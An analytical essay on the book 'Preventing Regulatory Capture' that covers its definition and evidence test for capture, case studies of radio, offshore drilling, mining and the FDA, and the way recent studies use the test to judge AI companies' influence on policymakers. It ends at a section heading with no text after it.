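# "Preventing Regulatory Capture" and its use in judging AI companies' influence on regulators

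## What the book argues and how it defines capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses the rules or the agency meant to restrain it for its own benefit. Political scientists were describing cases at American regulatory commissions by the 1950s, economists built a general theory in the 1970s, and commentators now use the word after almost any financial crash, oil spill or mine explosion. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of essays by seventeen scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set out to define the word strictly enough for evidence to count against a claim of capture, and to ask how governments can limit capture without giving up on regulation. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard, and David Moss, of Harvard Business School, founded the Tobin Project, the non-profit research group behind the book. Writers on AI policy now draw on the book when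 they ask whether AI companies have captured the officials who oversee them.

### Stigler's theory and the question from Congress

Most modern arguments about capture start from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but it supplied the theory behind the idea. Regulation, Stigler wrote, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He analyzed it as a market in which firms try to buy the use of government's power to coerce, which no firm has itself. They can seek subsidies, control over who enters the market, rules that handicap substitute products, or fixed prices. Firms usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because new entrants would claim a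 share of any subsidy. The public tends to lose because each voter has little at stake in any one rule and little reason to study it, while the firms have a great deal at stake and can offer politicians campaign money and jobs.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that in the 1930s American states set tighter limits on truck weights where railroads ran short hauls and so faced the most competition from trucks. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report Carpenter's alternative explanation that long hauls were more common in sparsely populated areas, where roads are emptier and heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Stigler himself called his results on occupational licensing "not robust".

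Many readers concluded from capture theory that if industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, the cure is to abolish it. Carpenter and Moss call this step from diagnosing capture to dismantling regulation a central stratagem of Stigler's. His closing page, as Carrigan and Coglianese quote it, is more resigned. He wrote that a commission will behave differently only once its political backing comes from somewhere else. Still, the deregulatory reading had some good consequences. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the book, credits the old capture theory with helping to end anticompetitive rules for airlines, trucking and long-distance calls, to the public's benefit. Carpenter and Moss object to treating deregulation as the automatic answer.

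The book grew out of work in 2009, when Congress was rewriting financial regulation after the crash and Tobin Project scholars were advising members and staff on a proposed agency to protect consumers of financial products. According to the Tobin Project's *Preventing Capture*, a history of the work, policymakers kept asking, "How can we protect new regulatory agencies from the threat of industry capture?" The Republican staff director of the House Financial Services Committee and a Democratic congressman both asked for advice. Carpenter and the legal scholar Steven Croley wrote memos in reply, but they and Moss thought the existing research inadequate, and in 2010 the three proposed the book.

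In "Preventing Regulatory Capture", Carpenter and Moss argue that scholars often diagnose capture wrongly because several disciplines have accepted weak evidence for it. They also propose two hypotheses. The first is that deregulation doesn't always cure capture and may itself result from industry influence. The second is that governments can prevent capture, at least at the margins, so analysts should ask how much of it there is instead of sorting regulation into "pure" and "captured".

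### The definition

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* defines capture as the result or process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. A single favourable decision therefore does not qualify. Capture can occur "in law or application", so the definition covers both a statute that lobbyists have skewed in the industry's favour and an agency that has stopped enforcing a sound one.

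The public interest is the hardest part of the definition. Some people would measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and others by welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these measures, but they insist on a "defeasible" model, meaning a stated account of what the public interest requires that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong. A critic who says only that an agency "failed the public" has not supplied such a model.

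The requirement of intent narrows the concept most. An industry may benefit from a rule through coincidence, bureaucratic drift or mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit the industry too. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket (2021), points out that even an unbiased drug regulator will know more about large, old firms than about new ones, because it has more data on them, and may therefore approve their products more readily. An outsider would see this as favouritism. The companies that stood to gain most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 had fought both of them.

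To count a case as capture, the editors, Carpenter and Moss, require industry to "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. Read literally, this excludes a firm that lobbies hard for a harmful rule it sincerely believes in. But their wording is not quite consistent. When they discuss the shaping of ideas, they require harm to the public and deliberate effort for private benefit, which is easier to show than knowledge of the harm. They admit that their standard may cause people to miss real cases, but accept this because they think false alarms are far more common at present.

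The definition uses "regulated industry" as shorthand. Labour unions or activists could also twist regulation to their own ends, and the editors would accept "interest" in place of "industry". They keep to business because it has a special position with respect to regulation. From the parts of the definition they derive a three-part standard of evidence for testing any particular accusation of capture.

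### What captured regulation looks like, and how industry gets there

Stigler and his predecessors worried about firms that want regulation. In entry-barrier capture, established firms use regulation to keep competitors out, for instance through a requirement that a regulator approve every new trucking route. In corrosive capture, firms get regulation weakened, left unenforced or removed. The editors' possible examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. The editors add that deregulation voters have repeatedly endorsed is less likely to count as capture than deregulation an agency starts by itself. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure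 to expand it.

In cultural capture, regulators come to see the industry's view as the public interest, without being bribed or threatened. This could in principle lead to either entry barriers or corrosion, meaning weaker regulation. The editors expect corrosion more often, because a whole industry can unite behind "fewer rules", whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

The law professor James Kwak gives the fullest account of cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He writes that for two decades before the crash of 2007–2009, American financial regulators mostly gave banks what they wanted. But eminent economists supported free financial markets, and it is hard to prove that the agencies' policies were clearly against the public interest as anyone could have known it then. Kwak therefore asks why regulators found the banks' side so persuasive,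 and describes three channels of influence.

People trust those they see as part of their own group, even if the group was formed by chance. Officers on a Swiss military course, for example, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so a regulator could easily see the lobbyist across the table as one of her own. Status has a separate effect. In one experiment, participants offered more money to people whom the organisers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Bankers had wealth, glamour and Nobel laureates on their side, which matters to an official who must judge a risk model whose mathematics she cannot follow. The last channel is the relationship network. A supermarket cashier's pace depended on that of the colleague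 behind her, who could watch her work, unless the two rarely shared a shift. People care about the opinion of those they will meet again, and regulators meet industry constantly. The head of the American derivatives regulator said in early 2011 that, of 475 meetings in five months, more than 90% were probably with larger institutions or corporations.

These experiments establish that people in general behave this way, but their subjects were students, officers and cashiers. Kwak infers that the same behavior affects banking rules. He acknowledges that cultural capture is not necessarily capture in the book's strict sense, and that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it decided an outcome. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he again concedes that this is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. The editors make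 no allowance for this difficulty. They count cultural capture as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public and firms deliberately sought that policy.

Industry can also influence regulators through the experts they consult. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) observes that regulators depend on firms for information, that firms are the main audience for regulators' work, and that the best jobs for people with their knowledge are in the industry. Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago's business school, argues that the same is true of academic economists. They need company data, which companies will not give to researchers known for embarrassing them. Consulting and expert-witness work also pays better on the side of large defendants.

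Zingales's evidence is suggestive at best. He took the 150 most downloaded papers on executive pay from an online archive, dropped the surveys, and classified the remaining 144 by their abstracts. About 15% defended current pay levels or thought them too low, and 21% thought them too high. Papers in three leading economics journals leaned towards defending current pay, but only three papers, about 2% of the sample, came from those journals. A poll of leading economists is stronger evidence. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the rest to disagree that the typical chief executive earns more than they contribute. Zingales grants that boards may invite economists who already hold this view, but answers that economists would still have the same incentive to hold it. He also says that the capture of economists is "far from complete".

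These pressures can arise without anyone at a company planning them, so they don't fit easily within a definition based on intent. Moss and Carpenter treat them as an indirect route to capture, through the professions that agencies rely on. Wallach complains that the book applies the concept strictly when it criticises older claims of capture but loosely when it makes new ones, and he is right about the Zingales chapter at least.

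### Posner's objection

Richard Posner, a contributor who was then a federal appeals judge, would rather drop the word "capture". In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, Posner (2014) defines it narrowly as "the subversion of regulatory agencies by the firms they regulate". Under this definition, the firms must have overcome the agency, so a law that the legislature intended from the start as a favour to an industry does not count as capture.

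Posner's objection, as Moss and Carpenter summarise it, is that the term fits an older system of regulation. The older agencies each governed one industry, and firms could take control of them and use them against competitors. Since the 1970s, deregulation has removed much of that system, and newer regulation tends to apply across industries. Firms now mostly want weaker rules and lower compliance costs, and there is little left to "capture". Wallach quotes him as suggesting that "perhaps in the interest of clarity the term regulatory capture should be retired".

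The editors agree with Posner about the facts but still find the term "capture" relevant, because they favour a broader definition that includes corrosive capture. This is more a choice of vocabulary than a rebuttal, and Carpenter has since moved some way towards Posner's view. In his ProMarket essay, he expressed doubts about the word, which he said had become "too sexy for its own (or our) good" and which critics apply when they merely dislike a policy. He still thought the phenomenon was important, and held that anyone who keeps the word should diagnose capture by rigid empirical criteria.

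### Strong and weak capture

Regulation can still benefit the public after an industry has captured the regulator, so the editors distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the net benefit of regulation but leaves it above zero. Under strong capture, the influence does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency.

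Moss and Carpenter express this as a formula. B is the benefits of a regulation, K is its costs, and C is the loss that capture causes, whether by lowering benefits or by raising costs. The threshold η (eta), which is zero or higher, is the net benefit a policy must reach to be worth having. Without capture, the regulation is desirable if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong when it makes such a regulation undesirable, so that B − K − C falls below η. The cutoff between weak and strong capture is therefore C = B − (η + K).

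The following figures are invented, with η = 0 throughout.

| Case | B | K | Cutoff for C | Actual C | B − K − C | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate loss | 100 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 15 | Weak |
| Larger loss | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50 | −10 | Strong |
| Pervasive but weak | 500 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 200 | Weak |
| Limited but strong | 100 | 95 | 5 | 10 | −5 | Strong |

The last two rows show the difference between pervasive and strong capture, which are easily confused. Capture is pervasive or limited depending on how far industry influence bends regulation, which is the size of C in the formula. It is strong if the regulation no longer does net good, and weak if it still does. In the third row, capture is pervasive but weak. Industry has destroyed half of a net benefit of 400, but the public would lose the remaining 200 if the regulation were abolished. In the fourth row, capture is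 limited but strong. Industry has taken only 10, but the regulation was barely worth having to begin with, so even that small loss means it now does net harm. Moss and Carpenter expect pervasive capture to be strong more often than not, but warn that the association is far from perfect.

Whether capture is strong depends on the threshold as well as the loss. Setting η to zero compares the regulation with having none. If η were 20 in the first row, perhaps because some other policy would do that much good, the cutoff would drop to 20 and a loss of 25 would make the capture strong. Two people can therefore agree on everything an industry has done but disagree about whether the capture is strong, because they are comparing the regulation with different alternatives.

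The editors suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread and strong capture rare, since credible evidence of strong capture is hard to find. This argument is weakened by their demanding standard of proof, which makes credible evidence of any capture hard to find.

Strong capture often justifies deregulation when it takes the form of entry barriers, because the public gains when a rule that only keeps competitors out is removed. In strong corrosive capture, however, the firms' aim was to escape constraint. Removing the remaining rules would give them the rest of what they wanted and leave the danger that justified regulation. An agency that does little real supervision can even protect an industry from effective oversight. The corporate lawyer Richard Olney described this effect in 1892, when he advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce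 Commission, because it satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss caution that his letter proves only what one interested observer expected.

For strong corrosive capture, the editors therefore recommend replacing the whole regime with one that imposes the necessary constraints. They give two examples. The US Interior Department broke up its offshore drilling regulator after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and France replaced its medicines agency after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

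## How to test a claim that a regulator has been captured

Carpenter and Moss use their definition to set out three things that anyone alleging capture ought to show. First, the claimant must offer a defeasible model of the public interest. Second, the claimant must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. Third, the claimant must show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move. Carpenter and Moss call showing all three the "gold standard". Someone who can show only two may still have a useful argument, but should be careful about how much it establishes.

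The editors aren't sure that any American case fully meets the standard. The closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former agency that controlled entry to the airline business. In 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they supervised, and critics openly accused the board of running a cartel. Even in this case, proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy is "elusive", according to the editors.

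### What counts as evidence

Nobody can show that a regulator has moved away from the public interest without a model of what that interest is. Suppose a critic says that an agency should keep adding drilling inspections until one more would cost more than the spills it prevents. Others can then check the numbers or dispute whether cost is the right measure. "Preventing Regulatory Capture" accepts that such value judgements are never certain, and requires only that the claimant state one and defend it.

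To show a shift, the claimant compares what the agency did with that baseline, using the text of its rules, its inspections and penalties, or its decisions on permits. The editors reject the shortcut of looking at who gained and inferring that the policy was meant to benefit them. Stigler recommended this shortcut, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will nearly always find some.

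Some economists have inferred capture from who benefits from a rule. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and called this "predation by regulation". W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust standard once they had complied with it, and presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive because of inertia, public support, or the many obstacles to policy change in American institutions.

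Carpenter (2014) argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that generations of researchers have found correlations between agencies' decisions and industry's wishes, but few have ruled out innocent explanations. Carpenter thinks historical and statistical research can still support qualified claims of capture, and urges scholars to name the mechanism they have in mind. This is good advice because fear of lawsuits should leave different evidence than hope for industry jobs.

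Evidence of action and intent might include lobbying records, correspondence and draft rules whose timing links them to the change in policy. Accusers often leave out this evidence and offer a motive instead. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* compares them to a detective who learns that a murdered man had quarrelled with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel is a reason to question the son, but it isn't enough to convict him. The book takes the same view of a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a senior job at a regulated company.

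A suggestive quotation isn't enough to show capture either. Scholars have cited Richard Olney's 1892 letter about the Interstate Commerce Commission for decades, and it has even been read on the Senate floor. The letter is some evidence of intent, but it can't establish what the commission went on to decide, or why.

Because nobody can run a randomised experiment on the writing of a rule, the editors set a mild causal requirement, which is a plausible cause of an appreciable part of the policy shift. Anyone alleging capture must still consider what else could have produced the same policy, and most of the accusations in the book's case studies run into difficulty on this point.

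### Radio and offshore oil

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission had to fit 732 broadcasting stations onto 89 wavelengths without interference, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*. A wider broadcast band would have made room for more stations, but the commission refused to expand it. Capture theorists, especially Thomas Hazlett, explained the refusal as a favour to existing broadcasters, who gained from scarcity.

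David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record for their chapter of the book. Hazlett had relied heavily on one periodical, *Radio Broadcast*. As Wallach recounts their findings, radio engineers opposed expansion because they feared interference, manufacturers because it might make existing sets obsolete, and amateurs because commercial stations would take more of the usable spectrum. Broadcasters disagreed among themselves, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero", since nothing indicates that broadcasters even tried to exert improper influence. This comes close to refuting the charge of capture, but it doesn't prove that the commission decided well, because people who might have started new stations, or listened to them, were probably poorly represented in the argument.

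The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the offshore drilling regulator that the Interior Department broke up after the Deepwater Horizon spill, looked far guiltier. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, writes that at first glance it is "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history". There was bribery and excessive gift-giving, and there was drug use and sexual misconduct involving employees and their industry counterparts. The agency also collected royalties from the companies it regulated and developed technical standards with them. Many observers concluded that it had neglected safety for the sake of revenue or out of friendliness toward the industry.

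Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public administration, doubts both explanations. Most of the scandalous behaviour occurred in the revenue unit in Colorado, while the safety regulators worked mainly near the Gulf, according to *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), The Regulatory Review's report on a seminar he gave. The separation wasn't perfect, since employees in an offshore office in Louisiana had also accepted improper gifts.

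Carrigan's doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), examined the budgets, hearings, governing statutes and spill records of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Congress complained mostly about the agency's revenue collection, and gave it more money. If MMS had sacrificed safety to revenue, one would expect revenue collection to have gone well and the complaints to have been about safety. Over the fifteen years to 1997, the budget for managing offshore energy fell by 38% in real terms, and the part for regulation fell by 24%. Offshore staff dropped from almost 1,100 to 853, while revenue staff grew from 466 to 691. In a regression on 27 years of budgets, each extra dollar for revenue collection was associated with about $2.10 less for the offshore side, until Congress let the agency use some rental income to cover its costs. That is only a correlation in a short series, but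 it looks more like two units competing for funds than a joint effort to maximise revenue.

The push to drill came largely from elected politicians. In 1995 Congress suspended royalties on new deep-water leases in much of the Gulf. Over the next five years, the average depth of Gulf oil production increased by almost 18 feet a month, up from less than four. A 2006 law required MMS to offer 8.3 million acres for lease, 5.8 million of which had been off limits. Even the agency's friendly style of regulation had official backing, since the Clinton administration promoted negotiated rules and MMS won awards for its reforms.

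Offshore spills fell from almost 380,000 barrels in 1965–1970 to about 10,000 in 1992–1997, but Carrigan warns that a good routine record can hide the risk of a rare catastrophe. He says he neither proves nor disproves that MMS neglected its duties.

His evidence establishes that forces other than the oil companies could have produced lax regulation, but it leaves open whether the companies were behind some of those forces. The book's definition covers capture through legislation, and Carpenter and Moss think that once an industry has tilted a statute, an agency will find it very hard to return to serving the public interest. So if Congress ordered the drilling, a critic can fairly ask whether the industry persuaded it to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) still counts the industry's "long exploitation of a weak government agency"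 among the causes of the disaster. The editors cite the break-up of MMS as an example of how to deal with strong corrosive capture, but their own contributor doubts both that diagnosis and the benefits of splitting the agency.

### Coal mines and medicines

Disasters in American mines repeatedly bring new laws and tougher enforcement, but enforcement then weakens. Critics say the industry has captured the Mine Safety and Health Administration. Gordon and Hafer (2014), in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, offer a different explanation, that regulators are lenient with firms when their political superiors want them to be, and stop when the superiors change or the public starts paying attention. Their statistical analysis of how the agency responded to mining accidents supports this. Moss and Carpenter report that political appointees measurably affected enforcement beyond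 the industry's influence, even after the analysis allowed for strategic behaviour.

Wallach concedes that many people will find the distinction between a captured agency and an "electorally sanctioned pro-business government" too fine to care about. But it matters for the test, because if voters chose an administration that promised lighter regulation, a critic who defines the public interest by majority choice can't show a shift away from it. The objection from the oil case applies here too, since mining companies can also try to influence elections and appointments.

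A critic who prefers welfare economics needs figures like those in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, which treats disasters as shocks that raise the expected cost of future accidents for nearby mines. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18–80%, but productivity fell by 11%, and the lost output was worth about two and a half times the estimated value of the added safety. That ratio depends on the value assigned to a life, and it doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. Even so, a critic can't assume that the stricter period after a disaster serves the public better.

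There is a different reason to suspect capture at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It decides whether a medicine can be sold, so a captured FDA could keep its favourites' competitors off the market. But in an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, Carpenter said that capture fails to explain most of the agency's history, because drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its growing powers.

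Carpenter is more open to the charge of corrosion. His *Corrosive Capture?* (2014) examines the tension between the FDA's autonomy and the drug industry's influence. According to Wallach, he is sympathetic to the idea that the agency's reliance on fees from drug companies has let their lobbies "shape the conversation about how drugs ought to be regulated", resulting in hurried and lax reviews. Unlike most accusations, this one includes a mechanism and a direction. It is much harder to settle whether reviews became too fast. *Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008) describes how some critics blame the agency for letting unsafe drugs through, while patient groups and investors blame it for holding back new ones. An accuser therefore has to say what the right balance would be, although complaints from both sides don't prove that the FDA has found it.

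Looser definitions make it easier to claim that a regulator has been captured. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Cost of Capture* (2020) describes corporate capture in the drug industry as corruption in which industry exerts "undue influence", "often" at the public's expense. By that definition, undue influence can count as capture even when the public loses nothing. Two people can therefore read the same evidence about the FDA and disagree about whether it has been captured only because they define capture differently.

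### When the regulator needs the industry's information

Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, offers a reason why even an honest regulator may look captured. His *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014) starts from the debate after the 2007 financial crisis over whether to break up the banks, leave them alone, or strengthen their regulators. In his model, a legislature decides whether to hand regulation of a firm to an agency, but the firm knows far more than anyone else about what each policy would do. In a later version, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, the agency can learn about a policy's consequences only by monitoring the firm's attempts to regulate itself.

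In an invented example, a ban is worth 0 to the public, no regulation is worth −20, and regulation by an all-knowing agency would be worth 50. The real agency depends on what it can learn from the firm, and the best rules it can write with that information are worth 30. An official who cares only about the public will choose those rules, but an outsider will see that they fall 20 short of the ideal and that the firm profits from the gap, and will suspect capture. McCarty calls the firm's gain an "expertise rent" and finds that a legislature may even prefer an agency sympathetic to the firm.

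Moss and Carpenter conclude that an agency's design or an advantage to industry is not enough to infer capture, especially where the subject is complex. They add that in some complex fields, such as American drug regulation, the regulatory process itself produces enough information to overcome the problem complexity poses.

The result depends on assuming that an agency could obtain accurate knowledge if it spent enough money, and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. Wallach objects to both assumptions, and the second objection seems more damaging. If the firm doesn't know how dangerous its product is, the regulator gives up some control and gets poor information in return, and the 30 in the example might be 5 or −40. Wallach also reads the model as describing a weaker kind of capture, while the editors use it to explain why people see capture that isn't there. The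 editors are right on the book's definition, unless the firm deliberately keeps the agency ignorant. That would count as action and intent by the firm, and someone claiming capture could look for evidence of it.

### Do the book's own authors pass the test?

Susan Webb Yackee's chapter in "Preventing Regulatory Capture" studies rules that the Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. She infers capture where an industry took a sustained and disproportionate part in rulemaking and consistently got its way against other political actors. Wallach objects that she never states what the public interest required, and that one can't tell from her data whether businesses captured the agency or had the better argument.

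Wallach makes a similar complaint about Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's chapter, which presents the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a victory over capture. Every former chief counsel of the FDA had opposed the attempt, and the law might have forced the agency to ban cigarettes, so people could oppose it without being under the industry's influence. Philip Morris later lobbied for FDA regulation, and Wallach thinks it is easy to argue that the company wanted protection from new competitors. It is selective to find capture when an agency declines to regulate tobacco but not consider it when the largest tobacco company asks for regulation.

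Wallach worries more broadly that calling an agency captured shuts down debate. Anyone who then defends the agency's policy sounds like a mouthpiece for industry, and the critic no longer has to explain what was wrong with the policy. The editors have a good reply in principle, because they require critics to give that explanation by setting out a defeasible model of the public interest. But some of their contributors don't meet this requirement, which weakens the reply.

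### Is strong capture really rare?

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. The best support for this is that scholars examined some of the most famous accusations and found them poorly supported. If there is almost no evidence that the radio commission, a textbook example, was captured, there is reason to doubt less famous examples too.

But failing to prove any cases of capture is weak evidence against it if the search would miss most real cases. Suppose researchers examine four agencies picked at random, a share p of all agencies are strongly captured, and the researchers prove a real case with probability s. If they never wrongly conclude that an agency is strongly captured, the chance that they prove no cases among the four is (1 − ps)⁴. The table uses invented values.

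| Chance of proving a real case (s) | Chance of no proof if 5% are captured | Chance of no proof if 50% are captured | How strongly "no proof" favours 5% over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 9% | About 9 to 1 |
| 20% | 96% | 66% | About 1.5 to 1 |

Four searches that found no capture would be good evidence that capture is rare if the test were sensitive, but with an insensitive test that result is almost as likely when half of agencies are captured as when one in twenty is. The editors' test, which requires proof of intent, is probably closer to the insensitive test in the second row. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a later scholarly review, also notes that the definition sets a "high barrier" to establishing capture, though it mistakenly presents the general definition as a definition of strong capture only.

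The cases weren't a random sample either. Carpenter and Moss placed the radio, offshore oil and coal mine chapters in a section called "Misdiagnosing Capture and Case Studies of Regulatory Success". Notorious accusations also tend to follow disasters and scandals, so an industry that got a rule dropped before anyone noticed would never make the list. The four cases don't all fail in the same way. The radio accusation is close to refuted, while the offshore oil accusation remains unproven, and only refutations do much to show that capture is rare.

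"Preventing Regulatory Capture" also treats weak and strong capture inconsistently. It describes weak capture as widespread, yet it applies the same standard of proof to every form of capture, and hardly anyone has met that standard for weak capture either. If weak capture can be widespread without such proof, the lack of proof doesn't show that strong capture is rare. Telling the two apart requires estimating whether each regulation still does net good, which depends on its costs and benefits, not on anyone's intent.

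The editors' belief that false alarms outnumber missed cases is a sensible reason to demand better evidence from accusers, but it isn't an estimate of how many agencies are captured. According to a ProMarket essay on measuring capture, there are still no agreed metrics for making such an estimate, and too few qualified people to apply them without bias. The book's evidence comes mostly from American agencies, which work under judicial review, a free press and public comment on proposed rules. The editors credit these institutions with preventing the worst capture, so their belief carries less weight for countries where such checks are weaker.

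## How writers on AI policy use the test

Scholars could examine years of rules, budgets and inspections for the agencies in the book's case studies, but general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, have no such history. People began alleging capture before governments had written many rules for these systems. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, complain that commentators often mention capture only in passing, don't explain how it would happen, or consider only entry barriers. They also doubt the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture serve their own interests.

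Wei and colleagues' study cites eight of the book's chapters. Under its definition of capture, a policy outcome must go against the public interest and result from influence that industry exerts on policymakers through particular mechanisms. They adapt this definition partly from Carpenter, and they share the book's view that a policy failure without industry involvement isn't capture. But they leave out the explicit requirement of intent. The preprint of their study comes closer to requiring intent, since it describes companies exerting influence "to achieve that policy outcome", though a company can aim at an outcome without knowing that it harms the public.

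A firm that sincerely but wrongly opposes a useful rule could count as having captured policy under the two-part definition. Wei and colleagues also drop the words "consistently or repeatedly", so a single bad decision can qualify. Their definition is easier to apply because evidence of what executives knew rarely becomes public, but it relies almost entirely on the public interest to distinguish capture from ordinary successful lobbying.

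### What experts thought in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. They did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and picked out the ones they thought mattered most in AI.

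| Channel of influence | What happens | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and goals policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
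| Media capture | Companies influence journalists | 7 |

These counts show what well-placed outsiders worried about, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a policy. The interviewees also chose from a list that the researchers had drawn up.

The interviewees' examples are more useful than the totals. They described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and that officials feel they are losing these arguments. Others complained that companies withheld information about their models and training data. The last complaint matters because McCarty's innocent explanation of why regulators can look captured fails if a company keeps them ignorant on purpose. But companies also hide technical details from competitors, so secrecy alone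 doesn't show that they intend to mislead regulators.

Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect market competition, and two of them played it down. One said that developers weren't trying to protect a market because their products weren't yet a commercial success, which is now out of date. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer, however, said that entry barriers could arise when large companies get their existing practices written into law and competitors have to match them.

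Most interviewees did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations of capture could be premature while the debate continued. Both judgements date from early 2024, so they can't show whether American policy is captured now.

The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This makes it hard to supply a defeasible model of the public interest that others will accept. "Preventing harm" is too vague to serve as one, since nearly any rule could pass or fail it. A critic can defend a more specific goal, but the verdict will persuade only people who share that goal. A light rule that seems about right to someone who puts innovation first may look like capture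 to someone who puts safety first.

### Counting reports of influence

Other writers on AI take less from the book. Dean Ball cites it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) when arguing against a central AI regulator. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists it among works that have documented capture extensively, although the book's editors think much of the documentation of capture is poor.

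In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) cite *Preventing Regulatory Capture* once, for the idea that capture steers regulation to benefit industry at the public's expense. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a private discussion forum for researchers. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in total, and none in 11 of the Reuters articles.

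The numbers depend heavily on the source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. The numbers also depend on who labels the articles. Two members of the team labelled each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, but another team might have settled on different labels.

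A reported mechanism is far from proof that a regulator has been captured. One of the most common categories was "elusion of law", which includes companies disregarding privacy, copyright or antitrust rules. A report that a regulator had punished a company for breaking the law could therefore add to the count, even though it would be some evidence that the regulator was doing its job. Under the book's standard, the articles can provide leads about what companies did, but they can't supply a model of the public interest or show that policy moved away from it because of the companies. Birhane and colleagues accept much of this, writing that their results don't address any causal effect on regulatory outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, which describes the findings as showing the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and urges policymakers to treat the industry's power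 as an emergency.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower suspicion that companies gain control by overwhelming regulators with technical information. American agencies often make rules by notice and comment, in which they publish a proposal and must consider the public's responses. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many as businesses themselves.

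Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone give industry this kind of control. They also cite Carpenter's warning against inferring capture from who got their way. Their result weakens the simplest version of the suspicion. However, they removed reports that commenters had appended to their submissions, where a company might put a lot of technical material. They also didn't measure which comments changed the agencies' minds.

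### Safety rules as a target

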